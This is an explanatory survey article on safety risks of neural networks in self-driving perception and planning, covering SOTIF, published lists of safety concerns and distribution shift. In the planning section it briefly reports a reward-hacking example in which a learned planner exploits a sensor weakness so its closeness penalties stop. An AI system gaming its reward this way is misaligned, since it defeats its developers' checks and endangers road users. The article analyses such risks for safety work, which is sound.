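# Safety risks of deep-learning components in self-driving vehicles: what surveys of perception and planning have found

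## How self-driving systems use learned components, and how an error becomes a hazard

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a person. Many times a second, it reads cameras and other sensors, works out what is on the road and where those objects are heading, and steers, accelerates and brakes accordingly. Much of the software now consists of deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights that developers fit to examples rather than from hand-written rules. Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, date the turn towards machine learning to 2005. That year, a car called Stanley used machine learning to win an off-road race for driverless vehicles that none of the 15 entrants had finished the year before.

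The engineering body SAE International grades driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5, with higher levels leaving less to a person. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system watches the road, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system handles emergencies itself, but only under stated conditions, and Level 5 has no such limits. These conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), which the international standards organisation ISO (2022) defines in its standard 21448 as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". They may concern place, time, weather or the vehicle's speed. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a city is using it outside its ODD, and in ISO's example the car then fails to react to a stop sign.

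An operational design domain (ODD) described in words, such as "city streets, daylight, no snow", does not specify every detail in the pixels a network receives, including the colour of each coat and the angle of each shadow. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, consider a full specification at that level of detail impossible because the combinations are practically infinite.

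### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 12 metres to stop. It covers the other 8 metres in a little under 0.6 seconds, and everything the software does before the brakes take effect has to fit into that time.

A self-driving system first senses its surroundings. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures the distance to surfaces by bouncing laser light off them, and radar measures range and speed even in bad weather. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) also lists satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which supply the car's own location and motion. At this stage, the output is raw pixel grids and 3D point clouds, with no people identified in them.

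A detector takes an image, a point cloud or a fusion of the two, and outputs a box for each object it detects, with a class label such as "pedestrian" and usually a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. While only a shoulder and one leg are visible past the van, the pedestrian's score may stay close to that threshold for several frames.

A tracker receives the boxes frame by frame, links those that belong to the same object, and estimates the object's velocity from its change in position. A single box gives only a person's location, but three or four linked boxes can show that the person is walking into the lane.

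The prediction component takes these tracks, often with a map, and outputs likely paths for each road user over a horizon of several seconds, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). The pedestrian might keep crossing the lane or stop at the edge of the van. The planner uses those forecasts and the route to produce a trajectory, which specifies where the car should be at successive moments. In this example, the trajectory is a firm stop short of the pedestrian. The controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects small deviations as the car moves.

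Any of these stages can be a neural network or a classical algorithm. Grigorescu and colleagues describe systems that mix the two, such as a deep-learning detector that feeds A*, a classical path-search algorithm. The camera detector is nearly always a network, and the predictor usually is. Trackers often combine a learned detector's boxes with hand-written matching rules. Planning long relied on rules and search but is now moving to learned models. Control remains mostly classical.

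This modular design lets engineers look at the output of each stage after a failure and find the one at fault. Its weakness is that each stage depends on what the previous one passes on. If the detector outputs no box for a pedestrian, the tracker has nothing to link, the predictor has nothing to forecast, and the planner computes a smooth trajectory through the space the person occupies. Even a correct output loses information. Kapse notes that a box and a label leave out the surrounding context, which might include the pedestrian looking at a phone. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that a detector may score well on detection metrics that are only weakly related to good planning.

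### How developers train the learned stages

Most of these networks come out of supervised training. Developers collect $m$ examples, each an input $x_i$ paired with a right answer $y_i$. For a detector, the input is an image and the answer is the set of boxes that annotators drew on it. For a predictor the answers come free, since the recording shows where each road user went next. For a planner the answer can be the path a human driver took, in which case the method goes by the name of imitation learning. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the network's responses $R(x_i;\theta)$ lie as close as possible to the answers. Grigorescu and colleagues give the simplest version, with squared error:

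$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left(R(x_i;\theta) - y_i\right)^2$$

Classifiers normally use a different error measure, but the sum has the same form. It includes only collected examples and weights them equally, whether they show an empty road or a child in front of the car. The method also assumes that the examples represent what the car will encounter and that these conditions will not change.

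### End-to-end models and VLAs

Developers train an end-to-end model as a whole, without separately designed stages, to turn sensor data into a driving path or control commands. The idea is older than the deep-learning boom. Kapse describes ALVINN, a 1989 system that took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units and output how sharply to turn.

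The term "end-to-end" has since broadened. Guan and colleagues point out that many current end-to-end systems keep internal maps, object lists and grids of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because their training ties all of these to the final driving behaviour. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo similarly says that the phrase describes a training strategy rather than an architecture. If the model plans a path closer to the pedestrian than the recorded driver's, training passes the error back through the planning layers and changes the weights of the layers that process the image. In a modular system, training adjusts the detector's weights only for errors in its own bounding boxes.

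Most recent models output a trajectory instead of pedal and steering commands. Other software can then check the trajectory for collisions before the car follows it. Joint training makes a failure harder to trace to any one part.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is an end-to-end model with a vision-language model at its core, the kind of network that can answer questions about a picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write its action at time $t$ as

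$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$$

Here $x$ contains the camera images, the car's speed and steering angle, and sometimes lidar data or an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". $F$ is the vision-language model, and $H$ converts that model's internal representation into an action, which can be a list of waypoints, a speed and curvature profile, direct control values or text. Some VLAs do all of this in a single model, while others are dual systems, in which a slow language model gives guidance and a faster planner produces the path. VLAs are already in production cars. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that the Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of the second version of its VLA on 22 September 2026.

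Real products mix the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects together with learned numerical representations. A vision-language model runs alongside it to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lane itself is clear. A "world decoder" receives both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then verifies. The pedestrian behind the van calls for the faster sensor fusion encoder, because language models can take a long and unpredictable time to respond. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that "milliseconds really matter" when an object appears from behind a parked car.

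In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo argues for its own product, calling the verifying layer non-negotiable and warning of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end designs. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo and its rivals Tesla and Wayve differ less than any of them admits, and notes that Wayve's diagram of its apparently single model contains a "safety expert sub-system".

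### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation tests a planner on recorded driving, such as a recording of the van scene in which a human driver braked in time. The planner receives the recorded sensor data and outputs a path, and the evaluators measure how far that path lies from the one the human drove, for instance as the average distance between matching points. The planner's output does not affect the recording, so even if its path would have hit the pedestrian, the next frame still comes from a car that has braked.

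In closed-loop evaluation, the planner controls the car, in simulation or on the road. If it brakes late, the next frame shows the pedestrian closer, and the planner has to deal with the result. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop evaluation by what moves the other road users and where the car's observations come from. In an open-loop test, both the movements and the observations come from a driving log. In a typical closed-loop simulation, algorithms move the other road users and the simulator generates the observations. The DriveE2E benchmark combines the two approaches by simulating the car's observations but moving other road users along recorded paths, so a pedestrian follows the same path whatever the car does.

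Open-loop tests are popular because they need little computing and are easy to repeat, but they cannot measure recovery from a mistake, and there is evidence that good scores on them can mislead. Closed-loop simulation does measure recovery, but it needs more computing and is only as accurate as the simulator's reproduction of real streets and people.

### From a wrong output to a hazard

The earlier safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a failed component or a software bug. A network can miss a pedestrian without such a fault, while the chips work and the code runs as written. ISO 21448 addresses that case under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from weaknesses in a system that works as built. ISO singles out machine learning as an area where such weaknesses matter.

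The standard's cause-and-effect model links a weakness in one component to the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch illustrate it with a type of stop sign that is new to the detector.

| Step | Meaning | The unfamiliar stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification, or a limit on what a component can do | The network does not generalise to signs unlike those in its training data |
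| Triggering condition | A circumstance on the road that activates the insufficiency | Such a sign stands at the junction |
| Output insufficiency | A wrong, missing or late output from the component | The network does not recognise the sign correctly |
| Hazardous behaviour | Dangerous driving by the vehicle as a whole | The car does not stop |

Abrecht and colleagues add a step before these, the "safety concern" that causes the insufficiency. In this example, the concern is that the training data contained no similar signs. Their paper lists fourteen such concerns.

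If the network instead mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also requires a stop, a test would still count a classification error, but the car stops and no hazardous behaviour follows. How much an error matters depends on what the later stages do with it, and often on how long it lasts. In the van scene, at ten frames a second, one missed frame uses up 1.4 of the 8 spare metres, and six in a row use up all of them.

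Other components can also intercept an error. ISO calls an insufficiency "single-point" if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour and "multiple-point" if it does so only together with weaknesses elsewhere, as when a camera detector and an independent lidar detector both have to miss the same person. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 2 motorway assistant follows an incorrect path, which causes harm only if the driver is inattentive and the driver-monitoring camera fails to detect the inattention. An end-to-end model leaves fewer chances to intercept an error because it outputs the driving path directly. Only a trajectory check or an alert driver can then correct a wrong output.

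The same wrong output can have quite different origins. In another example from Abrecht and colleagues, the detector misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, a pattern that an attacker computes in order to fool the network. The weakness there is brittleness, and more photographs of rare signs would not cure it. For this reason they want engineers to begin with the sources of errors and not with the errors themselves. (The patch fits the standard a little awkwardly, since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.)

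### Exposure times severity

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Abrecht and colleagues use the common form of this definition, which multiplies severity by exposure, or how often a situation occurs. A rare situation with severe consequences can therefore carry as much risk as a frequent one with mild consequences.

Ordinary training accounts for exposure but not severity. Frequent situations fill most of the training set and so contribute most to the sum of errors, but the sum does not weight errors by the harm they could cause. If a training set contains 9,990 parked cars and ten pedestrians emerging from behind vans, a network that gets every car right and every pedestrian wrong is 99.9 per cent accurate.

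Developers can make training account for severity by multiplying each example's error by a weight. If each pedestrian in the imagined set counts a thousand times, the ten of them make up half of the total weight. Showing the network grave cases more often, which Abrecht and colleagues call "adjusted exposure", has a similar effect. Both methods require someone to judge in advance which cases are grave and by how much, and both need examples of those cases. The training set has no examples of the unfamiliar stop sign, so no choice of weights would change how the network responds to one.

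## How the surveys classify the safety risks

Since 2019, several groups of researchers, many of them at carmakers and suppliers, have tried to list the ways a learned component can fail, such as when it encounters an unfamiliar stop sign, and to identify the source of each failure. Their lists overlap a good deal but classify some problems differently, and nearly all of them cover only perception.

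### Safety in the 2019 survey

Grigorescu and colleagues gave one section of their survey to safety. They found no agreed definition of the word for deep learning, and worked with risk in the statistical sense, the average cost of a network's errors:

$$R(f) = \int L(x, f(x), y)\, dP(x,y)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is an input such as a camera image, and $y$ is the right answer. $L$ is the loss from answering $f(x)$ when $y$ is right, and $P$ describes how often each situation occurs on the road. Nobody knows $P$, so training relies on collected examples, which may not come from $P$. A car also meets a finite number of situations, and over a small number of them the loss can by chance be far above $R(f)$, even for the best possible network.

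The survey also reproduces a sample requirement for a pedestrian detector. The detector must locate a person 100 metres away to within 20 centimetres sideways, miss no more than 1 per cent of people and raise false alarms at a rate of no more than 5 per cent. The requirement assumes that the car can brake within that distance. It does not specify how the misses are distributed across frames. If misses were independent from one frame to the next, the detector would miss the same person in six consecutive frames once in a trillion times. But a detector that misses one person in a hundred for as long as that person is in view, perhaps because of a dark coat, would also meet the 1 per cent limit, even though it would make the car dangerous.

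Much of the safety section in Grigorescu and colleagues' survey is about the older standard, ISO 26262, which requires engineers to specify a component's behaviour in full and to verify each refinement against the specification. A neural network has a training set instead of a specification, and training does not verify the network because it only makes the network agree with that set. Grigorescu and colleagues therefore want written requirements for how developers obtain training, validation and test data, so that someone can check the data against those requirements.

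The faults they list are noisy sensor signals, the network's layout, the learning algorithm, the training set, and unexpected changes in the environment. They do not rank these faults or say how one relates to another.

### From nine concerns to fourteen

A year later, four engineers at the supplier Bosch proposed a more systematic list, based on the SOTIF standard, in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020). They defined a safety concern as an underlying issue that may harm a system's safety, either by directly causing a functional insufficiency or by making the system hard to assess.

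The researchers named nine safety risks. Four are about data: the development data may represent the real world badly, the world may change after training, the test data may overlap with the training data, and the labels may be poor. Three are about the network: it is incomprehensible, it is brittle, and its confidence estimates are unreliable. The remaining two are unknown behaviour in rare critical situations and performance metrics that ignore safety. They illustrate the last with a car with automatic emergency braking, travelling at 30 km/h, that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss is almost certainly harmless, yet common metrics count it the same as missing a person directly in front of the car.

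Willers and colleagues also matched the concerns with ten kinds of remedy. Getting the network to output reliable confidence values is listed as a remedy for five of the nine concerns. With a trustworthy measure of doubt, the system can give more weight to another sensor, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. But unreliable confidence is itself one of the nine concerns, and Willers and colleagues say that how to decide whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for driving is an open question. Much of the scheme therefore depends on a remedy that may not be available. Four other concerns have only one remedy each. The one for incomprehensibility is a set of partial methods, such as highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output.

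They also did not settle when a concern can be considered resolved. Many of the remedies produce a score, but for most of these scores, no analysis establishes how high the score must be for a network to be safe.

Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the first list, revised it in 2024 after feedback from other engineers. The revised list has fourteen concerns in four groups. Most of the driving examples below are based on theirs.

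| Group | Concern | Driving example | Compared with the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Limited specifiability of the ODD | No specification of a junction can cover every mix of light, weather, colour and texture | Split from "data is not a good approximation of the real world" |
| | Insufficient coverage of the ODD | A rare kind of vehicle appears so seldom in the data that the detector handles it worse than common ones | Split from the same concern |
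| | Distribution shift over time | Electric scooters reach the streets after data collection, and the detector labels their riders as pedestrians | Unchanged |
| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | Nearly identical frames from one video end up in both the training set and the test set | Unchanged |
| | Insufficient labelling quality | An annotator overlooks a half-hidden cyclist, so training treats the cyclist as background | Unchanged |
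| | Susceptibility to data biases | The data contain far fewer wheelchair users than walking pedestrians | Split from the real-world concern |
| | Domain mismatch | Developers train on images from one camera and fit a different one to the car | Split from the real-world concern |
| Network characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model-building process | A standard error measure penalises mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck | New |
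| | Uncertainty quantification challenges | The detector gives an unfamiliar object a high score for one of the classes it knows | Widened from "unreliable confidence" |
| | Brittleness | The detector finds a pedestrian in one frame and loses them in the next, though the scene has barely changed | Unchanged |
| | Incomprehensibility | Engineers cannot trace why the network missed a pedestrian, or show that they have removed the cause | Unchanged |
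| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Two detectors with the same test score have quite different hidden weaknesses | New |
| | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | A missed pedestrian far away counts as much as one nearby | Widened from "metrics ignore safety" |
| | Unknown predictions for rare cases | The test set contains no car of some very odd shape, so nobody knows what the detector will output for one | Unchanged |

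Only two of the five additional entries are new concerns. The other three come from splitting one old concern into four.

The original list treated the training process as a black box. Abrecht and colleagues added the model-building concern because choices made while building a model can do harm that later tests may not reveal. For instance, training a network to resist adversarial examples can lower its performance on ordinary images or its robustness to other kinds of corruption. Emphasising rare, grave cases can lower performance on common ones. Abrecht and colleagues ask developers to justify such choices with evidence about the side effects.

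The misalignment concern is that a component's intended, specified and actual behaviour may differ. In conventional software, an engineer implements the specification, but a neural network's behaviour emerges from data, error measure and architecture, none of which fully describes that behaviour. The authors concede that systems engineers could handle intentions and specifications, but they kept misalignment in the list so that systems, safety and machine-learning engineers would have to discuss it together.

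In their revision, Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in the network, but several of their entries do not fit this definition. Leakage between training and test data does not change the finished network, but it makes the evidence about it unreliable. When an engineer repairs a leaky test set, the score falls while the car drives as before, although the repair may change which network the developers choose to ship. Safety-agnostic evaluation and incomprehensibility are also mainly problems of evidence. The 2020 wording covers these cases better because it included whatever makes a system hard to assess.

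### Shorter lists

Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, get by with five entries. (HAD stands for highly automated driving.) They ask what a network lacks:

- generalisation, when the input differs from the training data, as when a network trained in European-looking cities drives in Asia;
- robustness, when dust, raindrops or squashed insects disturb the image;
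- explainability, since nobody can say which features and rules produced an output;
- plausibility, when the output breaks physical limits, such as a pedestrian of impossible size;
- efficiency, when the network needs more time or memory than the car's computer can spare.

They trace these weaknesses to two kinds of cause. "Inherited" causes come from the principles of present-day AI, and "acquired" causes come from how developers specify the operational design domain (ODD) and the data, and how they design, train and post-process the network. They accept the inherited causes as given and address only the acquired ones.

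Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, list only four insufficiencies: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic, and instability. They aim to build a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough. Each insufficiency leads to requirements, and each requirement needs evidence. Their worked example is automatic emergency braking for pedestrians.

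*Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) includes an unusual error type, incorrect internal logic. Schwalbe illustrates it with the rule that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. If a network's inner layers respond to an eye but its output contains no obstacle, an error has occurred between the two. Schwalbe trained small additional models on the inner layers of existing detectors to recognise such concepts, then checked whether the detectors' outputs were consistent with the rules. The checks exposed a substantial number of errors, and they can run while the car is driving. The thesis also sensibly drops black-box nature from its list of error types, since opacity hides errors rather than being one.

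The fourteen concerns have no separate entries for incorrect logic or implausible output. Both would probably fall under misalignment, where an engineer looking for a concrete check could easily overlook them.

The surveys disagree on whether efficiency should be a separate category. Abrecht and colleagues considered Sämann's category and decided against it, arguing that a late output can do the same damage as a wrong one, so latency is one more property to measure during evaluation. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of remedies by Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), gives some reason to keep efficiency separate. Developers often have to compress a network to fit a car's hardware, by removing weights or storing them with fewer digits. One such method shrank two older image classifiers by factors of 35 and 49 with no loss of accuracy. But other work in the survey found that naive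 compression makes networks easier to fool with adversarial inputs, which a team measuring only speed and accuracy would not notice. When the survey appeared, researchers had tested this mostly on image classification and small datasets, not on the detection tasks that matter in driving.

Houben and colleagues organise nine chapters by type of remedy, from better datasets to formal verification, rather than by type of risk. They conclude that most remedies address one weakness each, so a convincing safety case will need to combine many of them.

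### Network, data or world

The surveys classify the electric scooter example from the table differently. A detector trained before scooters were common labels the rider as a pedestrian, so the car predicts walking pace for someone travelling at 20 km/h. Sämann and colleagues call this a lack of generalisation and the four-part scheme calls it a simple performance issue, but both treat it as a weakness of the network. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a later overview from the supplier Continental, lists twelve concerns and places distribution shift over time under data. Abrecht and colleagues place it under open-world context.

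The surveys also classify rare critical situations differently. Schwalbe's overview classifies them as a data problem, while the list of fourteen includes them twice, as insufficient coverage in the open-world group and as unknown predictions in the evaluation group.

There is a decent argument for blaming the network when it fails on an unfamiliar object. A human driver who has never seen an electric scooter will still notice that the rider is moving fast. The driver and the network face the same world and both lack earlier examples, so the difference lies in the learner. Willers and colleagues make a similar point when they write that deep-learning algorithms pick up correlations in their data and not semantic or causal relationships. However, this argument leaves developers little to act on. Sämann's paper assigns such limits to the inherited causes and then sets them aside.

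Abrecht and colleagues keep two entries for distribution shift, separated by source, because the source affects who can act and when, even though the same detection method may serve both. If the training camera differs from the camera in the car, the developers can change one of them before launch. They cannot stop new kinds of vehicle from appearing, because that change happens outside the technical system, so somebody has to watch for it as long as the cars are on the road. ISO 21448 already requires such monitoring. Abrecht and colleagues say their grouping should help the relevant teams in a company take on their share of the work.

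That is a good reason to sort concerns by source, but the groups divide up the work more than they explain what causes errors. They match the parts of the formula for $R(f)$ fairly closely: $P$ is the world, the collected examples are the data, $f$ is the network, and $L$, together with the method of estimating $R$, belongs to evaluation. However, the risk depends on all these parts at once, so a given error rarely belongs to only one group. The scooter error would disappear if there were no scooters, if the training set had included them, or if the network generalised better.

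The authors accept this overlap, which does little harm in planning safety work because one remedy can cover two overlapping concerns. Sorting crashes by these categories would be difficult, however, because two investigators could assign the same crash to different groups and both be right.

### How much weight the lists can bear

Abrecht and colleagues based their catalogue on discussions among experts, not on a count of failures. It lists both poor labels and adversarial inputs, but the paper does not show which has led to hazardous driving more often, or whether either has led to any. The number of entries in a group does not measure the size of the risk.

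The agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people wrote many of them. Abrecht and a Bosch colleague, Shervin Raafatnia, worked on both the list of nine concerns and the list of fourteen. Raafatnia and Sämann also co-wrote the four-part scheme, and Abrecht, Sämann and Schwalbe contributed to the survey of remedies. Much of the work came out of one publicly funded German project, *KI Absicherung* ("safeguarding AI"). According to Schwalbe, the project's use case was pedestrian detection in single frames from cameras and lidar. This probably explains why the lists cover images and labels in detail but barely cover anything that unfolds over several seconds. Component suppliers also have good commercial reasons to think about safety one component at a time.

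There is also no way to be sure that a list is complete. Sämann and colleagues claimed comprehensive coverage with five categories. Broad categories make that easy, since almost any wrong output on new data counts as a lack of generalisation, but they give engineers little guidance. The Bosch list gained two concerns in four years, and both were already present in every network the earlier version was meant to cover.

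In a fairer test, researchers would give several hundred recorded errors from driving systems to engineers who did not help write the lists, then measure how often two engineers matched an error to the same concern and how many errors fitted none. Neither Bosch paper reports such a test. Until someone runs one, the lists work best as prompts for a team to ask about problems such as labels or leakage before release.

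Surveys of published research are also limited by what researchers chose to study. Grigorescu and colleagues observed in 2019 that most deep-learning papers on self-driving were about perception or end-to-end learning, and that local planning had received less attention. A risk can be missing from a survey either because it is small or because few researchers had studied it.

### What a learned planner adds

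Abrecht and colleagues cover perception networks trained by supervised learning and closely related methods. They exclude recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next in an internal memory, and any task with a feedback loop, in which the network's output affects its later inputs. They note that end-to-end systems bring further challenges. They also assume that people use the car as intended, so they do not consider cases such as someone using a motorway system on a mountain road.

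Planning is a feedback loop. In the risk formula, $P$ stood for a world that does not depend on the network. Once the network steers, the situations the car meets depend on how it drives, and the formula becomes

$$R(f) = \int L(x, f(x), y)\, dP_f(x,y)$$

where $P_f$ describes what the car encounters with $f$ in control. Every change to the planner also changes $P_f$. Developers could record human driving without bias, label it perfectly and keep the test data strictly separate, and they would still have examples from the human's $P$ and not the planner's. None of the fourteen concerns describes this. Distribution shift over time comes closest, but there the change arrives from outside, whereas here the car brings it about.

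This feedback also affects the detector. If the planner passes closer to parked vans, the detector has less time to detect a person stepping out from behind one. Detector test results gathered with a more cautious planner then no longer represent the conditions in which the detector operates.

Some of the concerns also apply to planners, but with different causes. Grigorescu and colleagues point out that recordings for imitation learning contain few crashes or lane departures. This gap in coverage arises because the recorded drivers drive well, so recording more of their driving closes it slowly. Planners that learn by trial and error in a simulator can practise these situations, but they tend to behave in biased ways on real roads, which is a form of domain mismatch.

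Other planning risks have no close match. In reinforcement learning, a planner learns by trial and error from a reward that developers write, and it may find ways to collect the reward without driving well. In the survey's example, a car penalized for driving too close to other vehicles learns to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they no longer register how close it is, and the penalties stop. Grigorescu and colleagues take this problem from a list of five in general AI safety research. The others are harmful side effects, objectives too resource-intensive to check often, dangerous exploration during learning, and distribution shift. Only distribution shift has a direct counterpart among the fourteen concerns, though a badly written reward would also count as misalignment.

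People tend to believe that driver assistance is more reliable than it is, and the 2019 survey also classifies this as a hazard that deep-learning components can create. Testing the network alone will not detect this hazard, and improving the network may make it worse, since drivers who rarely see errors have less reason to keep watching.

The surveys from 2025 and 2026 described earlier cover planners, but they classify designs rather than risks. They still provide some of the material needed to classify planning risks. Guan and colleagues' point that good detection scores are only weakly related to good planning extends the concern about safety-agnostic metrics from single objects to the whole drive. Kapse's example of a pedestrian with a phone shows that a risk can arise between components. A list of one network's weaknesses would omit this risk, because neither the detector nor the planner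 has made an error.

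## Distribution shift between the training data and the road

The risk formula $R(f)$ averages a network's losses over a distribution $P$ of situations. In practice there are two such distributions, one behind the training data and one on the road, and the same detector can do well under the first and badly under the second. The two differ partly because the planner affects what the car encounters. Most of the other causes, such as the weather, the country, the sensors and the passing of time, do not depend on how the car drives.

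### The same detector in more fog

Let $P_S$ be the source distribution, from which the training data come, and $P_T$ the target distribution, which the car meets in use. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as a difference between the two. Each has its own expected loss:

$$R_S(f) = \int L(x, f(x), y)\, dP_S(x,y), \qquad R_T(f) = \int L(x, f(x), y)\, dP_T(x,y)$$

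Training reduces an estimate of $R_S$, while the number of people the car fails to detect depends on $R_T$.

Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog, and that pedestrians are equally common in both. If fog makes up 5 per cent of driving, the overall miss rate is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

The company then opens a service on a coast where fog makes up 40 per cent of driving:

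$$0.60 \times 2\% + 0.40 \times 20\% = 9.2\%$$

The detector and its two miss rates are unchanged, but the overall miss rate has more than tripled, from 2.9 to 9.2 per cent. Fog now accounts for almost nine in ten misses, up from about a third. A developer who had measured the two rates separately could have calculated the 9.2 per cent before sending a car to the coast, but not from the 2.9 per cent alone.

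The same arithmetic can correct the training. In importance reweighting, which Liu and colleagues describe, developers multiply the loss on each example by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the training data. Here a foggy example gets a weight of 0.40/0.05, or 8, and a clear one gets 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of $R_T$. But each foggy image now counts nearly 13 times as much as a clear one, so a few bad labels among them could do a lot of harm. As with weights for severity, the method cannot help if the training set contains no fog. The same problem arises with fog much denser than any in the data, because the detector may miss far more than 20 per cent of people in it and nobody has measured how many.

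### New inputs and new meanings

A distribution of labelled examples has two parts, how often each input occurs and what the right answer to it is:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, uses the standard names for types of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. For example, fog may become more common, but a pedestrian in fog should still be labeled a person. In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes, so the same input has a different correct label. In label shift, some classes become more common but each looks the same as before, as when a car moves to a city with many more cyclists.

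Concept shift often arises through the labels, even for something as stable as a pedestrian. If developers add a class for scooter riders, the correct label changes for riders that annotators had marked "pedestrian". Two datasets can also follow different labelling rules, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other scores lower for applying the rules it learned. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) warns that scores from such tests mix these artefacts with real differences in appearance. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind for learning systems, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in how answers depend on inputs. The model needs information about what changed, such as new labelled examples.

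Covariate shift and concept shift are difficult to separate when the new inputs lie outside the training data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value in this case. The measure compares the right answer for an input under the old distribution with the right answer under the new one, but an input that never occurred before has no old answer. For example, data collected before electric scooters existed cannot determine whether a rider should count as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

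Chen and Xia instead pair inputs from the old distribution with nearby inputs from the new one, and compare the answers within each pair. The pairing comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto the other. The result is an upper limit on the loss in use:

$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + a\,S_{\text{input}} + b\,S_{\text{meaning}}$$

$S_{\text{input}}$ measures how far the inputs must be moved, and $S_{\text{meaning}}$ is the average difference between the paired answers. The factor $b$ depends on how much the loss changes when the right answer changes. The factor $a$ grows with how much a slight change in the input can change the network's output. For a brittle detector, $a$ would be very large, and the limit would probably be too loose to support a safety case. Chen and Xia tested their method on enzyme data and two image-classification sets, not on driving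 data.

### Situations, sensors and seasons

Abrecht and colleagues also distinguish the distribution of road situations from the distribution of sensor data. Engineers describe the situations in words, while the network receives pixels or laser points, with a separate distribution for each sensor. More fog changes the situations, which changes the camera and lidar data in different ways. A new camera changes the pixels in every image even if the streets stay the same. A company that only logs how many kilometres its cars drive in fog would therefore miss a lens that is slowly clouding over.

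Sensor position also matters. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) notes that lidar layouts differ between vehicles, yet most research assumes a fixed layout. One track of the 2025 competition required detectors to handle different lidar positions without retraining.

Abrecht and colleagues count new kinds of vehicle, the seasons, fashion and ageing sensors as shift over time. They list domain mismatch separately, and it includes regions missing from the training data, synthetic images and differences in how software normalises images. Seasons fit a little oddly under shift over time, because although the first winter after a summer launch is new to the cars, the developers could have recorded the previous winter.

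### Artificial damage and real weather

Researchers can measure the effect of a change in inputs alone by corrupting the inputs in a labelled dataset. The objects stay where they were, so the labels remain valid. The usual score is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of objects that a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the size of the region the two boxes share divided by the size of the region they cover together.

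*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to images, including noise, blur, snow and fog, at five strengths each. Faster R-CNN, then a common detector, scored 36.4 AP (average precision) on clean street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset and averaged 12.2 on the damaged ones. On simpler photographs it kept 60 per cent of its score. How much the pixels changed was a poor predictor of how far the score fell. Fog alters almost the whole image but leaves local detail in place, whereas impulse noise alters few pixels and had a drastic effect.

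Michaelis and colleagues also tested detectors in real conditions. A detector trained on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, kept 99 per cent of its score on rainy images and 85 per cent on snowy ones. One trained on daytime images kept 72 per cent at night. The rain result is less reassuring than it looks because many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road.

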